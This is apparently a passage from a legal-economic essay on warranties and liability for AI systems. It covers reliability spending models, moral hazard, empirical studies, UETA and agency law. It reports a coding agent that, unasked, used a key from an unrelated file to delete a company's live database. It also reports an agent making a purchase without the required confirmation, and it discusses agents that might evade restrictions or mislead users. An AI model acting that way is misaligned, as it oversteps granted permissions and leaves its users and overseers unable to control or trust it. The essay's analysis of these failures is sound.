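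Spence also showed that sellers can stop offering warranties if buyers underestimate the failure rate. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% but buyers believe it is 1%. Full cover for a $1,000 loss costs the seller $50 per customer, but buyers think it is worth only $10, so nobody sells it.

The other two theories concern prevention. In the first, a seller that pays for failures has an incentive to prevent them, and if it pays for all of them, it will invest in quality until further improvement costs more than it saves. George Priest's "investment theory", from 1981, recognizes that buyers can prevent failures too, so a warranty assigns each risk to the side that can prevent it at lower cost. Wehrt notes that cover often lapses if the owner opens the product, while parts the owner can't reach often have longer warranties. An AI developer might similarly cover losses from invoice totals its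 system invented, but not from a password the customer failed to protect. Some failures are harder to assign because either side could have prevented them. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, for example, the developer could have trained it to ask first, and the customer could have denied it access.

### A model of the developer's spending

Suppose a developer spends e dollars on reliability, which lowers its system's failure rate from a starting rate p0:

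p(e) = p0 · exp(−e/k)

Here k measures how expensive improvement is. Each additional k dollars cuts the remaining failure rate by about 63%, so the first million prevents more failures than the second. The system performs N tasks, each failure costs the customer L, and the developer bears a share s of that loss. The developer chooses e to minimise its total cost:

e + s · N · L · p(e)

It should keep spending until one more dollar saves only one dollar in expected compensation. At that point, the failure rate is:

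p* = k / (s · N · L)

If p* is higher than p0, the developer spends nothing, because even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Otherwise it spends k · ln(p0/p*).

The table assumes a million tasks, a loss of $2,000 per failure, a k of $1 million and a starting failure rate of 1%.

| Developer's share of each loss (s) | Spending on reliability | Failure rate | Compensation paid | Loss left with customers |
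|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.0 million | 0.05% | $1.0 million | $0 |
| 50% | $2.3 million | 0.1% | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 10% | $0.69 million | 0.5% | $1.0 million | $9.0 million |
| 5% | $0 | 1% | $1.0 million | $19.0 million |
| 1.2% | $0 | 1% | $0.24 million | $19.8 million |

A developer that bears half of each loss still spends about three-quarters as much on reliability as one that bears all of it, but one that bears less than 5% spends nothing. If every customer were in the building firm's position, the cap would put the developer's share well below 5%. In the compensation column, the developer pays out $1 million whether it bears 5% of each loss or 100%, because the drop in failures offsets its larger share of each loss. The amount it pays in claims is therefore a poor measure of how strongly liability affects its engineering.

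The threshold depends on how hard the system is to improve. If k is $10 million, the developer spends nothing unless it bears more than half of each loss, and even under full liability it spends $6.9 million and only halves the failure rate. Alignment problems that nobody yet knows how to solve probably have a high k, so liability may reduce them less than it reduces errors like misread invoices.

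Scale also matters, because a developer can spread the cost of one improvement over every task its system performs. A company with 50,000 tasks instead of a million, and the same improvement costs, would spend nothing on reliability even if it bore every loss in full. This is a problem for warranty law because the software company that promises its customers 99% accuracy may handle too few invoices to justify much research, while the developer of the underlying model handles enough tasks but has usually disclaimed all warranties.

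### Buyers who already reward reliability

In this model, compensation is the developer's only cost from a failure. In practice, customers also leave or refuse to pay as much. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that this often makes liability unnecessary. In their example, a $25 guard on a chainsaw prevents $100 in accident losses. Buyers who understand this will pay $25 more, so the manufacturer fits the guard even without the threat of a lawsuit.

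If an AI developer's customers know the failure rate, they will reduce what they are willing to pay by the losses they expect to bear themselves. A developer that compensates customers for 10% of each loss then bears the other 90% through a lower price, so it spends $3.0 million on reliability whatever share of the losses the law assigns to it.

Few customers are that well informed, so suppose they take account of 90% of the losses they would bear. The developer already spends $2.9 million without liability, and full liability adds only about $105,000. This reduces the combined cost of engineering and failures by roughly $6,000, but the two sides now have $1 million in claims to settle. Polinsky and Shavell report that in product liability cases, legal expenses average more than a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. At that rate, legal expenses would exceed $1 million, far more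 than the $6,000 saved.

If customers take account of only 10% of their losses, the result reverses. Without liability, the developer spends $0.69 million on reliability, and the combined cost of engineering and failures is $10.7 million. Full liability reduces the combined cost to $4.0 million, which would justify even $1 million in legal costs. The dispute over liability is therefore mostly about how much of their losses customers take into account.

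Customers notice dramatic failures. Polinsky and Shavell recount that Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Audi's US sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated suddenly, although a government study later found that the drivers were at fault. Polinsky and Shavell accept that customers react much less when losses are small, rare, delayed, hidden or hard to trace to the product. Many AI errors fit that description. If an AI invoice system overpays a supplier by $50, the error won't make the news, and the customer may never find out.

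Polinsky and Shavell expect market pressure to work best for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch those most closely. That suggests the case for liability is stronger for a specialist invoice tool than for a famous chatbot. In Wehrt's model of repeat purchases, a seller's reputation can replace an enforceable warranty if buyers discover faults quickly. Someone with a monthly AI subscription can cancel within weeks, but only in response to mistakes they have noticed.

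Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, object that markets often react too late. Defective Firestone tyres, for example, probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. They add that lawsuits sometimes uncover the information buyers respond to, so abolishing liability would weaken the market pressure that is supposed to replace it. Polinsky and Shavell recognise this effect but give it less weight. The effect seems particularly important for AI, because developers know more about errors than customers do.

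### How cover weakens the buyer's care

A customer has less reason to be careful when the developer covers its losses. Suppose an AI agent sometimes deletes files, and backups costing $300 a year would prevent $1,000 a year in expected losses. A customer who bears all of those losses will pay for the backups. If the developer bears 80% of them, the backups save the customer only $200, so the customer won't buy them. The customer will pay for backups only if the developer's share is below 70%.

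Restricting an agent to one folder is inconvenient and checking its changes takes time, so a customer will also do less of both if somebody else pays for the agent's mistakes.

Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, analysed products whose performance depends on both the buyer and the seller. Each takes the right amount of care only if it bears the whole loss, and they can't both bear it. Wehrt explains that the best available warranty therefore normally covers part of the loss and leaves both sides somewhat careless. The backup example is easier to solve because the customer either keeps backups or doesn't. With a share of 69%, the customer would still keep them, and the developer in the spending model would still spend $2.6 million. Review is harder because a customer can always do a little less of it.

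*An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (Cooper and Ross, 1988) uses similar reasoning to explain why most warranties end long before the product wears out. An AI developer might likewise want its warranty to end when the customer rewrites the system's instructions or connects it to new tools.

These models assume that the seller can't see how carefully the buyer uses the product. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can often see which permissions the customer granted and whether anybody approved a deletion. It could promise to pay for deleted files only if the customer had switched on backups. This would preserve much of the customer's incentive to be careful without reducing the developer's share of the loss, though some customers won't want the developer watching them closely.

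Small aircraft are unusually good evidence that legal protection changes buyers' behaviour. In 1994 the US Congress barred product liability claims against manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this cutoff to study owners separately from manufacturers, because a manufacturer can't redesign a plane it built 18 years ago. They used a sample of 20,000 aircraft, with records from 1982 to 2003.

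Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) reports that, in the published version of the study, a plane's probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% once it lost its legal protection. Owners flew these planes less, including at night, and people were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

That fall isn't all a gain, because part of it came from people giving up flights they would have valued. But pilots already had their own lives at stake, and they still became more cautious after losing only the right to sue. A business that risks only money might respond even more strongly to a generous AI warranty. The study doesn't show whether liability makes manufacturers design better planes, because it deliberately held the design constant.

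### Cheaper ways to cut liability

A developer can also reduce its liability by refusing difficult tasks. Suppose that 100,000 of the million tasks account for 8,000 of the 10,000 failures. The developer earns $5 per task, so refusing these would cost it $500,000. With full liability, it would then spend $1.4 million improving reliability on the remaining tasks and pay $1.0 million in compensation. Its total cost, including the lost earnings, would be $2.9 million, compared with $4.0 million if it had accepted every task and improved the whole system.

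The developer saves $1.1 million, but customers can no longer use the system for those tasks. If each task was worth $20 more to them than the price, they lose $2 million, so the refusals do more harm than good. Refusing is right in other cases, such as a task with an 8% chance of a $2,000 loss. The expected loss is $160, so if nobody can make the task safer, a customer who values it at $25 is better off without it.

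Some of the benefits of AI go to people who don't pay the developer, which Herbosch identifies as one of the few ways AI agents raise distinct problems for liability law. A developer that pays for the losses but can't charge for all the benefits will refuse too much.

Narrowing the uses permitted in the contract has a similar effect, except that the system may still perform the excluded tasks. If the terms exclude medical uses but the chatbot still answers medical questions, the developer has reduced its liability without preventing any errors.

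Developers can also raise their prices instead of improving reliability. In the spending model, a developer that bears 4% of each loss pays $800,000 in compensation and spends nothing on reliability. It can recover that money by adding 80 cents to the price of each task. Its customers are then buying insurance whether they want it or not. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that consumers gain from a safer product only if they value the improvement more than the increase in price.

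The most drastic response to liability is to stop selling the product. Helland and Tabarrok report that Cessna and Beech left the small aircraft business because of liability concerns and returned soon after the 1994 law. An AI developer might similarly withdraw a product from the customers most likely to claim.

### Studies of liability and product quality

Most empirical work on liability and product quality concerns physical injuries. Polinsky and Shavell reviewed the main statistical studies and found little sign that liability had made products safer. Priest compared accident rates in the 1970s and 1980s, when product liability was expanding quickly, and found no discernible effect. But his figures included many accidents unrelated to defective products, so they could have hidden a modest improvement.

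Studies of particular industries had similar results. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims and legal defence in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly after strict liability was introduced than before. John Graham's statistical study of US motor vehicle deaths from 1950 to 1988 detected no benefit from liability either. Graham examined five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and concluded that reputation and regulation would eventually have led to all the improvements, though liability sometimes sped them up.

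Richard Manning studied the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Lawsuits against its manufacturers rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, and the vaccine stayed the same.

Goldberg and Zipursky argue that this evidence is too thin to justify abolishing liability. Two earlier reviews of the same research had reached no firm conclusion. Goldberg and Zipursky also consider planes and vaccines unusual products. Much of the engineering that stops a plane from crashing is needed to make it fly at all, and biology and regulation leave vaccine makers few alternative designs. In the spending model, the vaccine has a very large k, so even a hundredfold rise in lawsuits might not change the vaccine. An invoice system is very different if its maker could improve it with another month of testing.

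The critics also cite a 1983 study in which George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives at large companies. It found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave designers no clear direction. Polinsky and Shavell set such interviews aside because they don't measure accidents. The interviews are still useful evidence about whether companies respond to liability, but they can't show that the response reduced accidents.

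Liability can make people less safe if it raises prices. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 2008 study by Randy Nelson and James Drews, which found that strict liability increased accidents in small aircraft because fewer people bought new planes and more kept flying old ones. Whether more expensive AI would have a similar effect depends on what customers would use instead.

The research closest to a commercial warranty concerns aircraft engines. *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2009) uses Rolls-Royce's data to compare two kinds of maintenance contract. Under one, the airline paid for parts and labour whenever an engine needed work. Under the other, it paid for each hour the aircraft flew, so Rolls-Royce lost money when an engine was out of service. The paper measures reliability by unplanned maintenance.

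Engines were about 25–40% more reliable under the contracts based on flying hours. The researchers had to adjust for the fact that airlines chose their own contracts. Without that adjustment, the difference could have appeared statistically insignificant, so the estimated size of the effect depends on their statistical model being right. The improvement is consistent with more frequent scheduled maintenance and better work at each visit, both of which Rolls-Royce controlled.

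None of these studies concerns AI. The engine study shows that a supplier may improve reliability when failures cost it money, even if nobody gets hurt, but it tested a payment method, not a legal duty. Many AI developers charge by the amount of text their models process, so a customer whose agent fails and starts again pays twice, much as an airline on the older contracts paid for every repair. A developer could instead charge only for completed tasks. It would then lose revenue with each failure, even if its contract disclaimed every warranty.

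## What changes when an AI system acts for its buyer

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage their bookings and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was working in a test copy of PocketOS's system when it hit a login problem. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an API token (a digital key) in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. That volume held the live database, and the backups seemed to disappear with it. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

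On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. So PocketOS's lasting loss was probably some days of emergency work, not three months of bookings.

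### What each supplier had promised

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. A warranty claim against either would start with what it had told customers before the deletion.

Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, described "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that might alter or destroy a live system. That is more specific than sales talk, and the command that deleted the volume seems to fit the description. Cursor could reply that "can stop" describes an ability and isn't a promise to stop any particular command. It could also ask whether PocketOS had switched the guardrails on, which Crane doesn't say. He does say that PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in its project settings, but a written instruction to a model doesn't block a command.

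Railway marketed its volume backups as protection for customers' data, but its documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". A court would probably read the two statements together and conclude that Railway never promised backups that would survive the loss of the volume.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane created the token to manage web domains, and he complains that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. He concedes that Railway's process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". A narrower token might not have saved the database, since a token for changing the live system's domains would presumably have needed access to that system.

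PocketOS's best complaint against Railway may be about design. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request sent by a program through the API deleted the volume immediately. Railway's chief executive, when Crane alerted him, answered that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". His reply came too late to be a promise, but it is some evidence of what Railway expected of its product. Hosting is probably a service, though, so PocketOS would have to prove carelessness unless Railway had made a specific promise.

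Crane quotes no promise from Anthropic, and PocketOS used the model through Cursor. A warranty claim against Anthropic would therefore lack a promise and probably privity.

Crane quotes the companies' marketing and documentation but none of their terms of service. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the international law firm, describes the usual terms for AI agents, which combine the familiar disclaimers and exclusions with a cap on liability at the fees the customer paid. The briefing, published ten weeks before PocketOS lost its database, gives "an AI coding agent deleting a database" as an example of a loss that suppliers generally exclude. If Cursor and Railway used similar terms, PocketOS could have expected to recover little more than its fees.

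Railway changed its API a few days later so that customers can now undo any volume deletion within 48 hours. It did so without a court order, after Crane's post had spread widely online. This fits the earlier evidence that customers and companies respond to dramatic failures. Tom's Hardware had seen no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### How actions differ from answers

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no damage until somebody acts on it, so telling customers to check the output makes some sense. An agent's mistake may take full effect before anyone can check it. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

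Clifford Chance notes that many contracts still tell customers not to rely on an AI system's outputs, and that for an agent this includes its actions. A customer who followed that instruction would have little use for the agent. A seller will therefore find it harder to argue that the customer caused its own loss by not checking the agent's work. A clear disclaimer of warranties would still protect the seller, because it doesn't depend on whether checking is practical.

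Sellers can restore the buyer's check by having the agent ask before it acts. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) discusses Operator, an early OpenAI agent. OpenAI meant it to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action, but a *Washington Post* reporter found that it had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking. A firm promise to ask first would be a warranty about alignment, and it would be unusually easy to test because the log would show whether the agent asked before buying.

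Desai and Riedl point out that an agent that asks for confirmation at every step will frustrate users who bought it to save time. Some users will then approve everything automatically, and the seller can blame them for the next mistake.

An agent also tends to have a more definite purpose than a chatbot. A company that sells an agent "to reconcile supplier accounts" has stated what the agent is for, which makes the fitness test easier to apply. A coding agent's purpose is broader, but it surely doesn't include deleting a customer's live database to fix a login problem in a test system.

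An agent with a definite job can still do badly without making an obvious error. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic let its model run a small office shop. Desai and Riedl recount that it sold goods at a loss and turned down a very generous offer. Each sale could have gone through correctly while the shop lost money. A warranty would cover that kind of failure only if the agent's seller promised a business result, such as a minimum profit margin, and few sellers would.

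Many of the losses appear in the buyer's own accounts and contracts. If a decorator's agent orders 100 tins of paint instead of ten, the decorator may owe the paint shop for all 100. The invoice makes this loss easy to prove, but Clifford Chance warns that contracts typically treat lost profits, regulatory fines and lost revenue as indirect or consequential, and exclude liability for them.

The buyer can argue that some of these losses are direct, since English law treats a loss that flows naturally from a breach as direct. If a supplier sells an agent specifically to pay invoices, an overpayment is clearly a natural result of its failure, so an exclusion of "indirect" losses may not cover it. This argument won't help if the contract excludes the loss by name, as many contracts do with lost data.

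### Several suppliers and one failure

Anthropic's model generated the command that deleted the database, Cursor ran it, Railway carried it out, and PocketOS had left the token in a file. The database would have survived if the model had asked first, if Cursor had blocked the command, if Railway had delayed the deletion, or if PocketOS had kept the token somewhere safer. Because each of the four could have prevented the entire loss, a court can't divide it among them by causation alone.

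Under warranty law, a supplier is liable only for its own promises, so a supplier that made none is not liable, even if it could easily have prevented the deletion. Every company in the chain therefore has a reason to let another company make the promises.

Under Priest's theory, the risk would fall on whoever could have prevented the loss most cheaply, which here was probably Railway. It needed only days to extend its 48-hour delay to the API, and that change also protects customers from other agents and from careless employees. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its data elsewhere, but a buyer may neglect such precautions if somebody else covers its losses. Teaching a model to ask before every destructive step would prevent failures at many more companies, but it is harder.

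A buyer also has to prove which promise failed, and its suppliers may hold much of the evidence.

| What PocketOS would need to know | Useful record | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Cursor's guardrails were on, and why they didn't stop the command | Settings and a log of blocked commands | Cursor and PocketOS |
| What instructions the model received | The full prompt, including Cursor's hidden instructions | Cursor, possibly Anthropic |
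| Whether the agent asked for approval | The session transcript | PocketOS and Cursor |
| What Railway told customers about the token's powers | An old copy of the token screen | Railway |

PocketOS also had what Crane calls a confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed rules it had broken, including "I guessed instead of verifying". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can produce whatever seems likely to please the user. The confession is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted.

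It doesn't even establish that the agent broke the rule it quoted, which prohibited destructive *git* commands. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and the agent had deleted a storage volume through Railway's API, which isn't a git command. Most people would say the deletion violated the spirit of the rule, but a seller's lawyer would point to the wording.

A log would be much better evidence, but Clifford Chance finds that older technology contracts rarely give customers the right to see an agent's logs, suspend the agent or get the supplier's help with an investigation. The buyer must prove the breach, so missing logs usually help the seller. Logs matter even more if an attacker may have been involved. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that cyberattacks could redirect agents against their own users. Without a record of what the agent had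 read, a buyer might not be able to tell whether it was hijacked or simply unreliable.

### Deployers between customers and suppliers

The car rental firms bought their software from PocketOS, so they would normally complain to PocketOS, whatever Cursor or Railway had done. A deployer generally has to answer to its customers for the AI it uses, as Air Canada did in the best-known case on the subject.

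After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. A linked page on the airline's site gave the real policy, which didn't allow refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims.

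Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument in February 2024. Mik (2026) explains in *A Warning on Agentic AI* that the tribunal regarded the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned negligent misrepresentation, not warranty. The tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Thorough testing might have defeated that claim, but it would not excuse a breach of warranty. Air Canada relied on its terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, so the decision offers little guidance on how well a disclaimer would have worked. The decision doesn't bind other courts. Who is responsible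 for an AI agent's actions is still unsettled in the United States, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*.

A deployer that has to compensate its customers may recover very little from its own supplier. Suppose a software company pays a developer $12,000 a year for access to a model. It builds the model into a booking agent and sells the agent to 100 rental firms for $3,000 a year each, promising that it never books the same car twice. One holiday weekend the agent double-books cars at every firm, and each firm loses $2,000. Even if the developer had given a matching promise, and neither contract excluded lost profits, a cap of one year's fees in both contracts would leave the software company badly exposed:

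100 × $2,000 − $12,000 = $188,000

The cap in the customers' contracts doesn't help the software company, because each firm's loss is below $3,000, but the cap in the developer's contract removes 94% of the software company's claim against the developer. A cap based on fees tends to protect the developer more than the deployer, because the developer receives only a fraction of what the customers pay.

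Clifford Chance finds that suppliers' indemnities mostly cover intellectual property claims and rarely extend to what an agent does. If an AI hiring agent rejects applicants unfairly, the employer may have to compensate them without a clear way to recover the cost. Suppliers also commonly make the customer responsible for complying with the law, even though they largely control how the agent behaves within the permissions the customer has set. Clifford Chance does not count how many contracts contain such terms, but its description closely matches the developers' terms from 2023.

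Liability therefore puts most of the pressure on deployers. They can respond to some of it by restricting permissions, testing the agent and requiring a person to approve important actions. Desai and Riedl cite a *New York Times* report about a company whose AI software quoted customers the wrong prices. The chief executive honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. Supporters of liability would hope for this response, though one company's experience proves little. However, a deployer can't retrain the developer's model, and a customer paying $12,000 has little influence over whether the developer does.

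### Mistaken orders under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

Every US state except New York, which has its own statute, has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. UETA defines an electronic agent as, roughly, a program that a person uses to start or answer transactions "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The decorator in the earlier example therefore can't escape the paint order just by showing that nobody approved it.

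The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool and thought that whoever uses a tool should generally answer for the results. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might let programs act autonomously, and suggested in their comments that courts could interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to include such programs.

Section 10 gives people a right to undo some mistakes. Suppose the decorator personally types "100" instead of "10" while ordering from a paint shop's AI agent, and the agent places the order at once. The decorator can cancel if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. After discovering the error, the decorator must promptly tell the shop and take reasonable steps to return the paint, and must not have used or benefited from the paint. A contract can't waive this right.

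The shop can avoid the problem by having its agent repeat the order and ask for confirmation. Few rules that affect AI sellers reward safer design so directly. A seller can disclaim an implied warranty without improving its product, but it has to change the product to avoid this problem.

The right is much less useful when the decorator's *own* AI agent orders 100 tins. Section 10 lets people cancel after their own mistakes, but the drafters' comments treat a program's mistake as a system error. The decorator might still be able to cancel if the shop failed to use an error-catching procedure the two had agreed on. Otherwise the general law of mistake applies. When only one side was mistaken, it usually helps only if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. An order for 100,000 tins from a small decorating business should make the shop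 suspicious, but 100 probably wouldn't.

The decorator would then have to pay the shop and claim against the company that sold the agent. UETA lets outsiders rely on automated contracts, but it makes an agent's buyer bear the cost of many of the agent's mistakes, and the buyer needs a warranty to recover that cost from the seller.

### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, called the principal, under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and contracts the agent makes with the principal's authority generally bind the principal.

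Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, thinks that AI agents are not legal agents. In her forthcoming article *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, which Mik reviews, she calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", not the legal agent of either. Agency requires two persons who consent to the relationship, and an agent must be able to pay for losses it causes, but software is not a person and has no assets.

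In 2011, Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued instead that the law should eventually grant legal personality to sufficiently independent software. Desai and Riedl worry that companies would use this to limit their own liability, much as Air Canada tried to do. A developer facing a warranty claim might argue that it had merely supplied a worker, as a staffing agency does, and had promised nothing about the quality of the work. If that argument succeeded, the buyer would be left with a claim against a program that owns nothing.

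DeMott's view is simpler for buyers. If an AI agent is a tool, the buyer can ask whether it did what the seller promised. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, ask whether a company can escape liability by pointing to the system's autonomy. It shouldn't be able to in a warranty case, because warranty liability is strict.

The tool view also helps when AI does the selling. Suppose a software company's sales bot tells a customer that an invoice system reads handwriting with 99% accuracy. If a human salesperson had said this, the company could dispute whether they had authority to make that promise. The question of authority doesn't arise for a tool, so a court could treat the bot's statement as the company's own, as the tribunal did in *Moffatt*. An entire-agreement clause might still keep the statement out of the contract.

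DeMott does see a limited use for some agency rules. Under the rule of apparent authority, a company is bound by someone's actions if it led an outsider to reasonably believe that person could act for it. DeMott suggests this could be a basis for liability when a company presents an AI tool to the public. Mik doubts the rule would often apply, because a customer talking to a shop's bot may not see the bot as separate from the shop. She also thinks the rule may be unnecessary, since a company is already responsible for the tools it uses.

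Another agency rule treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows about the job. DeMott thinks this could simplify litigation over opaque AI systems, while Mik urges caution because information in a model's weights is hard to extract and quite unlike human knowledge. The rule would strengthen a buyer's claim under the fitness warranty if the buyer had explained its needs to the seller's sales bot. But it might also cause a buyer to miss the deadline for notifying the seller of errors that the buyer's own agent had recorded in a log no employee read.

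Desai and Riedl agree with DeMott that AI agents are not legal agents, but they think agency law is a useful list of problems for engineers to solve. Kolt (2026) also uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, but Desai and Riedl find Kolt's proposed solutions too general for engineers to build.

In one of their examples, a manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, but doesn't say how. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because it was reasonable to believe that the manager would accept the cost. The same test could help a court interpret a promise that an AI agent "acts only within its instructions", since no customer can spell out every step. PocketOS's agent clearly failed that test, because no reasonable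 assistant would have thought that permission to work on a test system included deleting a storage volume using a key from an unrelated file.

A promise of accuracy does not cover an agent's loyalty to its buyer. In another of Desai and Riedl's examples, a shopper asks an AI agent for a record player under $450, and it buys a suitable one for $350. The same model is available elsewhere for $300, but the agent's maker has a deal with the more expensive shop. Because the agent did the job within the budget, an accuracy warranty would not cover the shopper's $50 loss, but a promise to act only in the shopper's interest would. Desai and Riedl want developers to train models for loyalty and disclosure in addition to helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

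Developers may hesitate to promise that an AI system will be loyal to its buyer. OpenAI's February 2025 model specification gave instructions from the platform and from the business using the model priority over the user's. In one example of approved behaviour, a shop's assistant declined to help a customer buy a competitor's product. That is acceptable for a shop's assistant, which nobody expects to be neutral, but it would break a promise of loyalty if a company had sold the same assistant as the customer's personal shopper. Desai and Riedl also recognise that AI companies will probably disclaim perfect operation in their terms of service, as other software companies do. A buyer therefore doesn't get a warranty of loyalty just because the model was trained to be loyal.

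For costly mistakes, Desai and Riedl rely less on lawsuits than on the systems that agents must use. In their example, a historian's agent tries to buy a rare book for $24 million, and her card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit. They add that shops and banks can refuse to deal with an agent that causes too many returns or disputed payments, which gives its maker a reason to improve it.

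A credit limit offers real protection, but a mistaken purchase within it would still go through. Technical checks can also fail completely, as they did at PocketOS, where Railway's system accepted a valid token and deleted the volume. A card company checks the limit carefully partly because it could lose its own money if the cardholder can't pay. But a hosting company on standard terms risks little more than a refund and bad publicity when it deletes a customer's database.

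## Writing, testing and insuring a promise about an AI system's performance

Some large customers now negotiate for more than a refund. Shelkey (2026), who leads the technology contracts practice at the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* that more deals include accuracy thresholds, performance benchmarks and a duty to fix the system when its output falls short. Two years earlier, many technology contracts covered AI only in a generic disclaimer or barely mentioned it. Shelkey sees the change mainly where AI does critical work for sophisticated buyers, and vendors still resist some of the new terms.

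### The parts of a performance warranty

Shelkey warns that accuracy thresholds take a lot of time to write. The promise "99% accurate on invoices" is specific enough to be a warranty, but the parties could still argue about, for example, whether an invoice with the right total and the wrong due date counts as an error. The wholesaler and the software company could avoid most of these arguments by agreeing on seven points before the system goes live.

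| Part | Example for the invoice system | Argument it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Read the supplier, total, due date and bank details, then pay | Whether the system should also have spotted a duplicate invoice |
| Conditions of use | Typed invoices in English, from a scanner of an agreed quality | Whether a cheap scanner caused the errors |
| Measure | An invoice is wrong if any of the four items is wrong | Whether a wrong due date matters |
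| Threshold | No more than 1% wrong in any quarter | Whether one bad afternoon is a breach |
| Testing | An outside accountant checks 2,000 random invoices a quarter | Whose count is right |
| Updates | A new model must pass the same test before it pays anyone | Which version the promise covers |
| Remedy | A fixed payment for each error above the threshold, and a right to cancel after two bad quarters | What the breach was worth |

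The measure needs the most care. A system that gets 96% of invoices right could meet a 99% promise by passing the hardest ones to a clerk, if it can tell which ones are hard, so the buyer should also limit how many it may pass on. The contract could also give worse errors more weight. A payment to the wrong bank account may be lost for good, while a payment two days late usually costs nothing, so a wrong account number could count as ten errors.

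Narrow conditions of use make a promise easier to keep but less useful. If 30% of the wholesaler's invoices are handwritten, a warranty limited to typed invoices covers only the other 70%, which are probably easier to process.

The developer may replace the model underneath a deployer's product, and the new version can be better on average but worse on one customer's invoices. The simplest rule for the buyer is that the promise covers whichever version is running. The deployer then has to test each new version, and it risks breaking the promise if the developer withdraws the old one before the tests are done. It could reduce that risk by promising accuracy only for as long as the developer has agreed to keep the current model available.

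### Promises about conduct

Besides promising results, such as an error rate, a seller can promise how a system will behave, for instance that an agent will act only within the permissions the customer has granted, log every action, and stop within five seconds of being told to. Shelkey recommends that contracts describe the workflows an AI system carries out, the decisions it makes, the systems it touches and the guardrails that apply.

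A breach of a conduct promise is often much easier to prove. If Cursor had promised PocketOS that its agent would use only the keys the customer had given it for the task, the record of a single API call would have proved the breach, without a sample of 2,000 or an argument about averages.

Ordinary software can enforce some of these promises. If the agent's account has no access to the personnel folder, it doesn't matter much whether the model tries to open it. The seller can also enforce a stop order by cutting off the agent's access instead of instructing the model to stop. Such a warranty gives the seller an immediate reason to build proper controls.

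Other promises depend on the model itself, such as a promise that it won't look for a way around a restriction or mislead the user about what it has done. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. A warranty of this kind would be the most valuable for alignment, and a seller could still offer one and pay for the failures. But a seller that can't estimate how often it will have to pay is unlikely to do so.

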